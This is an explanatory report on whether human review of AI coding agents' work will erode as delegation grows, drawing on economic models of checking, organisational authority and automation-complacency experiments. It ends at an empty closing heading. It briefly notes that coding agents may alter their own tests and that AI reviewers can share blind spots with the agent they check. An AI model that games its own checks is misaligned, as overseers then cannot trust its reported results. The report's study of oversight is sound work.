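# Whether human oversight of AI engineering decisions will erode as delegation to AI grows

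## What human oversight of engineering decisions means and how its erosion would show

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change what it does or undo the results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it in nearly these terms, with reducing risk as its main purpose. In engineering, human oversight means supervising the decisions an AI system makes in an engineer's place: how to design a change, whether the change is correct, and whether to release it.

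The question of oversight is most pressing in software, where many engineers now work with coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code through tools with few or no human steps in between. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a loop in which a model proposes an action, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model proposes another until the task ends. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Most of the evidence on oversight also comes from software. Engineers who design bridges or aircraft sign off their work under other procedures, so findings about code apply to them only by analogy.

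### One change to a payment program

Suppose an online ticket shop sometimes charges a customer twice. This happens when a phone loses its connection just after the customer presses "pay". The app resends the payment request, and the payment program treats it as a second purchase. Someone files a request to stop the double charges. The example is hypothetical, but the procedures described below are real.

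Someone first has to set the goal by deciding what counts as a double charge. It could mean two requests with the same order number, or two charges of the same amount to the same card within a few minutes. These definitions give different results when a customer intentionally buys a second identical ticket. Someone then has to design the program, deciding where it stores its record of recent payments, how long it keeps them, and whether it accepts or refuses a payment when it can't reach that record. Refusing it would lose a sale, while accepting it could charge the customer twice. Then someone has to write the code, and someone has to write tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen cases and compare the results with the expected ones.

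Suppose a coding agent does all of this. It decides to treat two charges as duplicates if they are for the same amount, on the same card and within ten minutes of each other. Its tests send one charge twice, confirm that the second disappears, and pass. But a customer who buys another ticket five minutes after the first will get a confirmation and no ticket. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and shows only to someone who looks for it. Because the code does what the agent intended, a reader who checks only for that will miss the defect.

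The change then needs approval. On GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, a proposed change to shared code is called a pull request, and it waits until someone accepts (merges) or rejects it. Each request has a page that shows the altered lines, the discussion and the results of automated checks, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Code review means examining the pull request before it is merged. A team can disable the merge button until at least one colleague has approved the change and the required checks have passed, according to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*. Payment code also falls under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Where a firm reviews such code by hand, requirement 6.2.3.1 of the standard, reproduced on the reference site WithPCI, calls for a reviewer other than the author, and then for management approval before release.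 "Management" here can be anyone with formal accountability for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so the process involves three people.

The last decision comes when the change fails. Someone has to connect the complaints about missing tickets with the new rule, switch the rule off, and work out which customers are owed what.

Each of these points involves a decision right, the authority to settle an engineering question, and a team can hand over some of these rights and keep others. Ferris and Bonilla studied an operator with no formal software training who used coding agents to build a working platform for a healthcare practice. She delegated the coding and much of the technical review, but she still approved each proposed approach, tested each change on a private copy of the system, and decided whether to release it.

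### The steps of delegation

Several arrangements fall between an engineer who takes suggestions and a system that nobody watches. The table sets them out for the payment change. Its last column matches them approximately to the ten-level scale of automation that originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The wording of the levels follows a later version in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard. The levels are numbered here from 1 (the system offers no assistance) to 10 (it acts without human intervention).

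| Step of delegation | The payment change | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests | The agent proposes a rule for duplicates; an engineer decides and writes the code | 2–4: offers options, or a single one |
| Human approves each action | The agent stops for permission before each command or edit | 5: acts upon approval |
| Human approves the result | The agent works alone and opens a pull request; a person merges or rejects it | 5 for the merge, 7 or higher for the actions before it |
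| Human watches and can interrupt | The agent writes and releases the change while an engineer follows along | 6: allows a limited time to veto |
| Human audits afterwards | Someone examines released changes at the end of the month | 7–8: acts, then informs the user, always or on request |
| No human looks | The agent releases the change, and the first reader may be a lawyer for the customers | 9–10: informs the user only if it sees fit, or acts alone |

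The FAA chapter advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should only suggest a preferred option, which is the level in the first row of the table. Ordinary work with a coding agent already goes beyond that level.

A single number per tool, however, can't show how its autonomy varies from one function to another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have a different level of autonomy. An agent might search the payment logs unsupervised but still need a person's consent to release anything. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) adds the authority to break a task into parts, to start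 new tasks and to rearrange who works with whom, which matters more in office work than in undersea work. An agent that may start its own tasks can influence the goal even if a person approves its code.

A more capable agent does not have to sit lower in the table. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. In practice, product settings determine much of an agent's autonomy. Anthropic documents several for its agent Claude Code, from a planning mode in which the agent edits no source files to one that skips every permission check. In "auto" mode, a second model rather than a person approves or denies each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several of its plans have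 started in that mode since August 14, 2026, unless the user has set another default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a smaller change of the same kind. Administrators can now let automated workflows run on changes by Copilot, GitHub's own agent, without a person first clicking to approve them. GitHub made the change because waiting for approval slowed down testing. Changes like these move work down the table, but that does not necessarily mean more errors get through.

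### Four things that can decline separately

Review coverage is the share of AI-made changes that a human looks at before they take effect. It is the easiest of the four to count, but also the easiest to misread. A team that lets agents fix spelling on the help pages without review, but reads every change to the payment code, has lower coverage but has probably lost little else. Even full coverage can leave a gap, because it usually refers to code. Wu and colleagues separate code review from the approval of an agent's actions because an agent can delete data with a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the code it hands over.

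Independent review is review by someone other than the person who set the AI to work. The engineer who asked for an end to double charges may have caused the misunderstanding with her own wording, and she is badly placed to notice it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested Copilot's change does not count. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number. If a team turns it on and requires only one approval, the requirement no longer guarantees that a second person has read the change. The AI reviewer may not be independent of the AI that wrote the code, either. In the healthcare case, the reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, and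 Ferris and Bonilla warn that the two may share blind spots.

Oversight is effective when it finds and corrects the errors present, which takes more than looking at a change or clicking approve. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person can do this only with causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. For the ticket shop, the reviewer must be able to block the merge, know that people buy identical tickets minutes apart, be alert enough to think of it, and want to stop a bad change more than she wants to clear her queue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring part as signal detection, the task of telling real signs of trouble from noise. In signal detection, false alarms are mistakes too. A reviewer who rejected every change would miss no defects but would also block every good change, so a catch rate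 needs a count of false alarms beside it.

When review has failed, the remaining safeguard is the power to stop or reverse the work. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A subtler example in software is a rollback that comes too late. The shop can restore last week's code in minutes, but that does not help customers who missed Saturday's concert because of a fault in it. The power to stop or reverse can also grow while the other powers shrink, and developers seem to want that trade. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

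### What counts as erosion

Oversight erodes when reviewers catch a smaller share of defects, weighted by the harm each would do if released. For each defect *i* that reaches the reviewer, let *h<sub>i</sub>* be that harm. The weighted share is the sum of *h<sub>i</sub>* over the defects caught, divided by the sum of *h<sub>i</sub>* over all the defects present.

Approval rates do not show whether human oversight is eroding. In the invented figures below, every defect is equally harmful, no change has more than one defect, and reviewers reject only defective changes.

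| Period | Changes | Defective | Caught | Approved | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 12 | 88% | 60% |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 100 | 5 | 3 | 97% | 60% |
| Later, if reviewers have slackened | 100 | 20 | 3 | 97% | 15% |

An outsider who sees only the approvals cannot tell the second row from the third. A drop in rejections, or in the number of people clicking approve, therefore does not prove that oversight has eroded.

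Weighting defects by harm matters as much as counting them. A reviewer who catches four misspelled labels but misses the vanished tickets has found 80% of the defects and prevented almost none of the damage. Under this definition, oversight can also erode while fewer defects reach customers. If the improved agent's reviewers caught only two of its five defects, oversight would have eroded from 60% to 40%, although three defects would reach customers instead of eight. And a team that ships ten times as many changes, with the same defect rate and the same share caught, releases ten times the harm without any erosion. Erosion describes only the human check, which is one part of how safe the product is.

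The fraction's denominator is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the defects that everybody missed. Researchers can plant known defects, wait for failures in use, or have a second team examine what the first one passed. The healthcare operator did something like planting defects to check her automated tests. She deliberately recreated past failures to see whether the tests would fail, because, she said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." One report in her project also had a misleading denominator. Its pass rate counted only the checks that had returned a result, so the rate looked good even though some checks had never run.

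### Three explanations of rising approval

Reviewers seem to approve more of agents' work as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part, while reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. The paper considers three explanations for these changes.

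Justified trust is the benign reason for approving more of an agent's work. The work has improved, or reviewers have learned where it is reliable. Habituation is a fall in scrutiny caused by repetition, beyond what a better record would justify. It is closely related to automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less because it has usually been right. Under overload, reviewers may distrust the code as much as ever but lack the time to check it. One practitioner whom Ferris and Bonilla cite went from a few hundred lines of new code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. According to the guidance attached to the PCI rule, code review is tiring and works best on small amounts at a time.

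Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation under a growing workload as the explanation. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect as closely as before. That premise seems too strong, because someone with good reason to trust a supplier has good reason to inspect less, and better code leaves less to comment on. The decisive gap, which they concede, is that they had no direct measure of the code's quality over time, so justified trust remains a possible explanation.

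Better evidence could show whether scrutiny declines because of habituation, overload or well-founded trust. If scrutiny falls with each further review while the defect rate stays fixed, that points to habituation. If it falls when the queue grows and recovers when the queue shrinks, that points to overload. If it returns after the agent's record worsens, the earlier decline looks like well-founded trust. The distinction matters because rotating reviewers might help against habituation but would do nothing for a team with too much to read.

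### Four expectations

Predictions about how growing delegation will affect oversight fall into four main groups. The first is that oversight erodes by default, because repetition and volume weaken checking unless somebody works to keep it up. The second is that oversight moves to goals and outcomes. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) found this shift in part among developers on Reddit, who put more of their effort into planning and passed some of the supervision to other agents. The third is that automated checks (tests, AI reviewers, formal proofs) replace human reading. Ferris and Bonilla compare this to the way proofs and test suites replaced the inspection of machine instructions once compilers wrote them, but they note that coding agents also guess at unclear intentions and may alter their own tests. The fourth is that law and professional duty preserve oversight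 because, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* states, AI systems cannot take on responsibility, so a human must remain responsible for the process that creates and releases software. The Council nonetheless accepts that, after a risk analysis, one blanket approval may cover many software patches, which would keep a responsible person in place but reduce the number of changes that person examines.

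## Economic theory: when checking an AI's work pays

Economists treat checking as worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. On this view, human checking can disappear even without habituation, overload or misplaced trust, because a reviewer who weighs the two correctly will stop checking an AI system once it makes few enough errors.

### The checking rule

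Let *p* be the chance that a change contains an error, *d* the chance that a check catches an error that is present, *L* the loss if the error ships, and *c* the cost of the check. An unchecked change has an expected cost of *pL*. A checked change costs *c* for certain, plus the expected loss from errors that the check misses, *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check therefore saves *pdL* and costs *c*, so it pays when

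*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The two sides are equal at an error rate of *c*/(*dL*). Above that threshold a reviewer should check, and below it she should stop.

Suppose a check costs the ticket shop $50 of an engineer's time and catches 60% of errors, and each error that ships costs $2,000. The threshold is 50 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or about 4.2%. The table compares an early period, when the agent makes an error in 10% of its changes, with a later one, when it makes an error in 2% and the shop ships ten times as many changes.

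| | Early: 100 changes, 10% with errors | Later: 1,000 changes, 2% with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from one check | $120 | $24 |
| Does a $50 check pay? | Yes | No |
| Expected cost per change if checked | $130 | $66 |
| Expected cost per change if unchecked | $200 | $40 |
| Errors shipped under the rule | 4 | 20 |

Shipped errors rise from 4 to 20, although the expected cost per change falls from $130 to $40. The share of errors caught drops from 60% to zero, so oversight has eroded completely. On these figures, the engineer is still right to stop checking, because checking all 1,000 later changes would cost $50,000 and prevent 12 errors that would have cost $24,000.

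A reviewer can apply the rule without knowing *p* or *d* separately, because their product is the share of her checks in which she finds an error. With these figures, checking pays as long as that share exceeds *c*/*L*, or 2.5%. A lower share can mean that the code is good or that the reviewer misses errors. Checking isn't worth its cost in either case, but a team with a weak reviewer would gain more from improving its checks than from doing fewer.

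### Weak checks and other people's losses

Suppose *d* halves to 30%, perhaps because agents' changes have grown longer or because engineers have lost practice at writing such code themselves. The threshold then doubles to 8.3%. At an error rate of 10%, the engineer still checks, but seven errors in every 100 changes ship instead of four. At 6%, she stops checking, although the code has as many errors as before. Deskilling can reinforce itself in this way, because people who check less get less practice, which makes the next check less worthwhile.

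Who pays for the error matters even more. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss, *L* is $200 for her and the threshold rises to 42%. At an error rate of 10%, she will skip a $50 check that would save the shop $120 on average. Legal liability is one way to raise her share.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller model on this split between a worker and an institution. The worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to verify the result. Catching an error is worth less than *L*, because the worker must then redo the task and may fail. If a repair takes $300 of the ticket shop engineer's time and succeeds three times in four, a caught error saves $1,200, and the threshold rises from 4.2% to 6.9%. Verification also has diminishing returns, so as the AI improves, the best amount of it shrinks before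 reaching zero.

The choice between manual work and delegation, by contrast, is all or nothing in their model, so an improvement in the AI can lower the quality of the finished work. In the default example, success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs him 6. A human succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose a worker can't spot any of the AI's errors and his own labour costs 1 per task. Manual work gives him 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1 = 3.5 and delegation gives him 3.1, so he does the task himself. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegation gives him 3.8 and he switches. The success rate of the finished work then falls from 75% to 70%. The worker is better off, but the institution, which has more at stake in each task, is worse off.

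Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate such a model from records, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That would be a very low *d*, but 39.5% and 36.8% differ by only one case, so the estimate does little more than illustrate the method.

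A person may defer to an AI that is less accurate than she is even when her interests don't conflict with her institution's. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that this can happen when she has full information, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort of solving the problem herself. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

### Formal and real authority

A reviewer may still have to approve work that they no longer check. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first, and each can put effort into learning them. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers, overruling the subordinate if he disagrees. If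 only the subordinate learns them, she keeps formal authority, but he has real authority because she approves whatever he proposes. She does so because his proposal is better for her than doing nothing, while choosing blindly herself could be disastrous.

In the model, she investigates less as the subordinate becomes more competent and as his aims come closer to hers. Let *B* be her profit from the best project, *e* the chance that the subordinate has learned the payoffs, and *α* the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the project he prefers. Learning the payoffs herself is then worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her, which is 75% of *B* if *α* and *e* are both 0.5 but only 19% if both are 0.9. She also investigates less when she is overloaded, because she has less attention to spare, and when the decision is urgent. If a product will soon be obsolete, each day of investigation uses up more of its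 remaining value, so she approves after a cursory look.

An engineer with thirty pull requests in her queue has formal authority over all of them, but she has real authority only over the few she has understood. Even reading the others carefully may not give her real authority over them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The ticket shop's agent did this when it chose ten minutes as the test for a double charge. A reviewer who saw only the finished rule never chose between it and a rule based on order numbers.

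Some of the theory doesn't apply well to AI. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because a subordinate works harder on his proposals when his boss is too busy to overrule him. A coding agent doesn't need that encouragement, so inattentive supervision loses its main benefit. The superior in their model also approves proposals she hasn't checked only because they assume that the subordinate's proposal can't harm her. They note that if one of the serious options would cause a loss, she can withhold approval until he gives her verifiable information that rules it out. Similarly, a reviewer who can't follow a whole change could refuse to merge it until she sees a test in which two deliberate purchases both produce tickets.

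### Human effort beside a capable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to this model. The AI identifies the firm's best option with probability *E*, without effort. A human employee must work to learn the options' payoffs, and the firm chooses which of the two decides. The employee works less as *E* rises, because his own knowledge is less likely to matter. Under a simple assumption about the burden of effort, he learns the payoffs with probability 1 − *E* if the AI decides and 1 − *βE* if he decides, where *β* is the value to him of the AI's choice relative to that of his own favourite. If *E* is 80% and *β* is 0.5, he has a 20% chance of learning the payoffs when the AI decides and a 60% chance when he does.

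The loss of human effort can outweigh the gain from the AI. Suppose the employee's favourite option gives the firm 80% of what its own best option would. In the same simple version, the firm earns 0.80*B* with no AI and 0.70*B* if it gives authority to an AI that succeeds half the time. The AI must succeed more than 75% of the time for the firm to gain from having it. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a weaker AI than it could build, or one whose choices the employee dislikes, to keep the employee from "falling asleep at the wheel". If the AI is nearly perfect, the firm should let it make the decision.

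The problem range is therefore in the middle, where the AI is good enough to discourage people but not good enough to work without them. The employee in this model searches for options rather than inspecting the AI's proposal for defects, so the model's percentages cannot serve as estimates for code review. He also deliberately reduces his effort. Any lapse of attention, such as psychologists study in people who monitor reliable machines, would add to that reduction.

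### What verification costs

The checking rule treats *c* and *d* as fixed, but several models from 2026 let them change with how a firm organizes its work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) consider work that consists of consecutive steps. A data scientist might let an AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then verify only the report. The whole chain then has one fixed verification cost. For five steps at $50 a check, checking only at the end saves $200, but the chance that everything went right is lower. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed 77% of the time; at 99% per step, all five succeed 95% of the time. Once the AI passes a quality threshold, long chains become worthwhile and the best arrangement changes abruptly. A firm could therefore remove several human checkpoints at once after a long period in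 which better AI changed little.

Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people already give to AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. That fits the theory, although it doesn't measure checking. The weak point for oversight is their assumption that a final check takes the same effort however many steps precede it. Even if that is true, the check may catch a smaller share of errors when it covers more steps. An engineer who reads the shop's finished payment code can't see which definitions the agent rejected three steps earlier.

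*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the problem to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the task equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome becomes known, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a bad investment. When a task is cheap to automate but costs more to verify than the firm will pay, it is in the firm's own interest to deploy the work unverified. An article from MIT Sloan applies this to software, where AI produces more code than anyone can audit line by line and firms often ship it anyway.

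Catalini and colleagues expect the unverified region to grow because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts, and experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. This prediction rests on assumptions about two cost curves, and the cost of verification could fall more than expected. They note that tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, and simulated practice for people, would work against this growth. In software, a test that runs in seconds considerably shortens the time it takes to find out whether code works. Their pessimism fits best where no one has thought to write the test, as with the vanished tickets.

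Checks also compete for a reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending her more of an agent's actions can make the outcome less safe. Its results come from applying the model to scored actions, with no human subjects. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a reviewer checks 100 risky changes, ten of them defective, and catches six. If she also has to check another 900 changes with nine defects among them, and fatigue cuts her catch rate to 20%, she reviews all 1,000 changes but catches only about four of the 19 defects.

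### The case for checking less

If full coverage can catch fewer defects than partial coverage, a fall in coverage may be an improvement. This can be true even without fatigue, because the checking rule applies to each change separately. Suppose 100 of the ticket shop's 1,000 later changes touch payments and have an error rate of 11%, while the other 900 have a rate of 1%. The average is still 2%. Checking only the payment changes costs $5,000 and saves $13,200. Checking the rest would cost $45,000 and save $10,800. A shop that cut its coverage from 100% to 10% in this way would be using its engineers well, and could put the saved hours into design or better tests.

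Needless checks also do harm by raising false alarms. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of good changes. If 10% of the AI's changes are bad, she rejects six bad changes and about three good ones in every 100. If only 2% are bad, she rejects about one bad change and three good ones, so most of her rejections are mistakes.

Human judgment can also add less than people expect. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible benefit. This policy depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy, and an agent that has misunderstood a request may be confident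 and wrong.

A team that can easily undo a change may not need to approve it beforehand. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead and the superior evaluates the project later, stopping it only if leaving it in place would do more harm than reversing it. When the mistake is a misplaced button on the shop's website, this is plainly better than making every change wait for an engineer.

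### What the rule takes for granted

The efficient case holds only if its numbers are right, and the error rate is hard to know. The ticket shop's engineer needs about 120 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of her checks would find an error. By then the agent may be running on a different model. Once she stops checking, she also stops learning about the error rate, so it can rise unnoticed until customers complain.

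A random sample is a cheap way to find out whether the error rate has risen again. Checking 50 of the 1,000 later changes costs $2,500 and saves $1,200 in caught errors, for a net cost of $1,300. If the error rate had returned to 10%, leaving the next 1,000 changes unchecked would cost $70,000 more than checking them. The sample is therefore worth checking if the chance of such a rise is above about 2%, provided that it reveals the rise in time.

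*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) takes a related approach, in which an organization continually adjusts an AI's authority as it learns how well the AI performs. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated workers learn from their peers as well as their own results, and seeing colleagues use AI without verifying its work makes doing the same more attractive. Verification can then collapse across a group without any matching improvement in the AI. Reviewers also can't easily judge their own *d*. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were about equally confident on every task, although their detection of defects varied substantially.

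Errors may also share a cause. If each of 1,000 changes has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the shop can expect about 20 errors. If there is instead a 2% chance that one flaw runs through all of them, the expected number is still 20, but the shop will lose either nothing or $2 million. A single $50 check is then worth $24,000, because it may expose the flaw in all 1,000 changes. When errors share a cause, a few early checks are therefore very valuable, and most later ones are redundant.

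Shared causes are more dangerous when they make two checks miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors together miss 16%, but they miss 40% if they have the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems can share blind spots. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates incidents that make later incidents more likely, and finds that people should keep control for longer when this effect is stronger. When human work became more expensive in the simulations, people held control for less time and incidents increased.

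The other number that is easy to get wrong is *L*. Suppose that one shipped error in 1,000 costs the shop $5 million, perhaps by exposing customers' card details, and the others still cost $2,000. The average loss rises to about $7,000 and the threshold falls to 1.2%, so the engineer should now check at an error rate of 2%. Yet if the shop estimated *L* from its last 100 failures, there is a 90% chance that none of them was the expensive kind. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) offers a formula that weighs the cost of referring decisions to people against a penalty for each error an agent makes alone. Using a single penalty for all errors would hide this problem.

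For tasks with such consequences, an alternative to using an AI, with or without checking its work, is to give the task to a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that rigorous monitoring may cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

### Competition between firms

A manager who wants to keep human checks may have to drop them if rivals do without. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this point as part of a larger argument that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by AI. It argues that as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, firms face pressure to hand authority over to them. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind and may become uncompetitive. Because firms and workers expect this shift, they invest less in human skills, which speeds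 it up. The paper also argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed human labour and thought, and that they have less reason to do so as that need declines.

Under the checking rule, how far competition erodes oversight depends on how much of the harm from errors firms can leave to others. A firm that bears all the harm gains no competitive advantage by skipping checks that save more than they cost. At an error rate of 10%, the ticket shop that checks has an expected cost of $130 per change, while a careless rival has one of $200. But if nine-tenths of the loss falls on customers who cannot recover it, the careful shop's own cost is $58 and the rival's is $20. The rival can then undercut the careful shop, even though the total cost of each of the rival's changes, including customers' losses, is still $70 higher. Law and customers can both change how much of the harm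 firms bear.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that reinforces the danger. They show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have repeatedly organized around new technologies and redirected them. In engineering, a costly failure might lead customers to demand human review, and the card industry already requires a separate reviewer where firms review payment code by hand. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their growing economic power to shape the policy and public opinion that might have restrained them, which partly answers the objection. Jedlička aims to widen the range of plausible futures, and the critique does not establish that resistance would come in time.

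Rob Wiblin raised a different objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own the AI systems, they also keep the income. Duvenaud argues that ordinary competition still creates a race to the bottom, even if every AI is perfectly aligned with its user. Wiblin's objection is stronger for income than for oversight, because shareholders, in Aghion and Tirole's example, own the company but have limited control over its board.

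## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Economists can model when a reviewer should stop checking, but they mostly take her catch rate as given. Psychologists have measured catch rates since about 1950, usually by asking people to watch instruments or search images for something that rarely appears.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people might monitor machines badly just when the machines work well. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who once brought a process smoothly to a new level may now overshoot, just when an unusual fault requires more skill than average. Bainbridge also worried that later generations of operators would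 lack the experience of the first, who had run the plant by hand before it was automated.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a firm installs a computer because it decides better than the operator. The operator then has no good standard for judging the computer's decisions and can only ask whether they look acceptable.

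Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to code review. A reviewer can spend an hour on a pull request and run the program, and each change gives her something new to read. But the reviewer is in the operator's position when she does not know what the correct behaviour would be. Bainbridge advised that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

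### Complacency in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that monitoring suffers in this way. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed low or stayed high throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

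After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were detecting roughly a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability were detecting roughly four in five. The groups differed in how steadily the automation performed. Its average quality cannot explain the gap, because the second group experienced both levels of reliability.

In a further experiment, people no longer had to steer or manage fuel, only monitor the automation. They detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently see the failures, so the problem in the first experiment was how people divided their attention. This is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, that it affects experts as well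 as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. An engineer who reviews an agent's changes between her own tasks works under the conditions that produced complacency in these experiments.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction that they could have checked.

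In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

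Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have seen that each was wrong by glancing at the instruments. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and lost about two where it was silent and four where it misled them. The aided group would have done worse if errors on the twelve events where the aid failed counted more than about 1.8 times as much as other errors. A coding agent that handles routine cases well but fails on the payment rule could likewise reduce the number of errors while increasing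 the total harm.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, in a new experiment with 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs. The second member of each pair helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If two people had each missed 31% of events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting flashes on a screen as people working alone.

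The experiments with pairs do not establish how valuable independent review is in engineering, because both members watched the same screen at the same time and used the same aid. A colleague who opens a pull request the next day has not seen the agent's running commentary and has no partner watching beside her. She may still check less carefully if she knows someone else has approved the change.

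Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling professional pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this correlation was found after the fact, and careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with. In a later experiment with students, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced errors by holding participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. What people are accountable for seems to matter, so accountability may do little to reduce a reviewer's errors if she answers only for the length of her queue.

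Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. So a person's report of having checked something is weak evidence that they did.

### What happens as automation takes over more of the task

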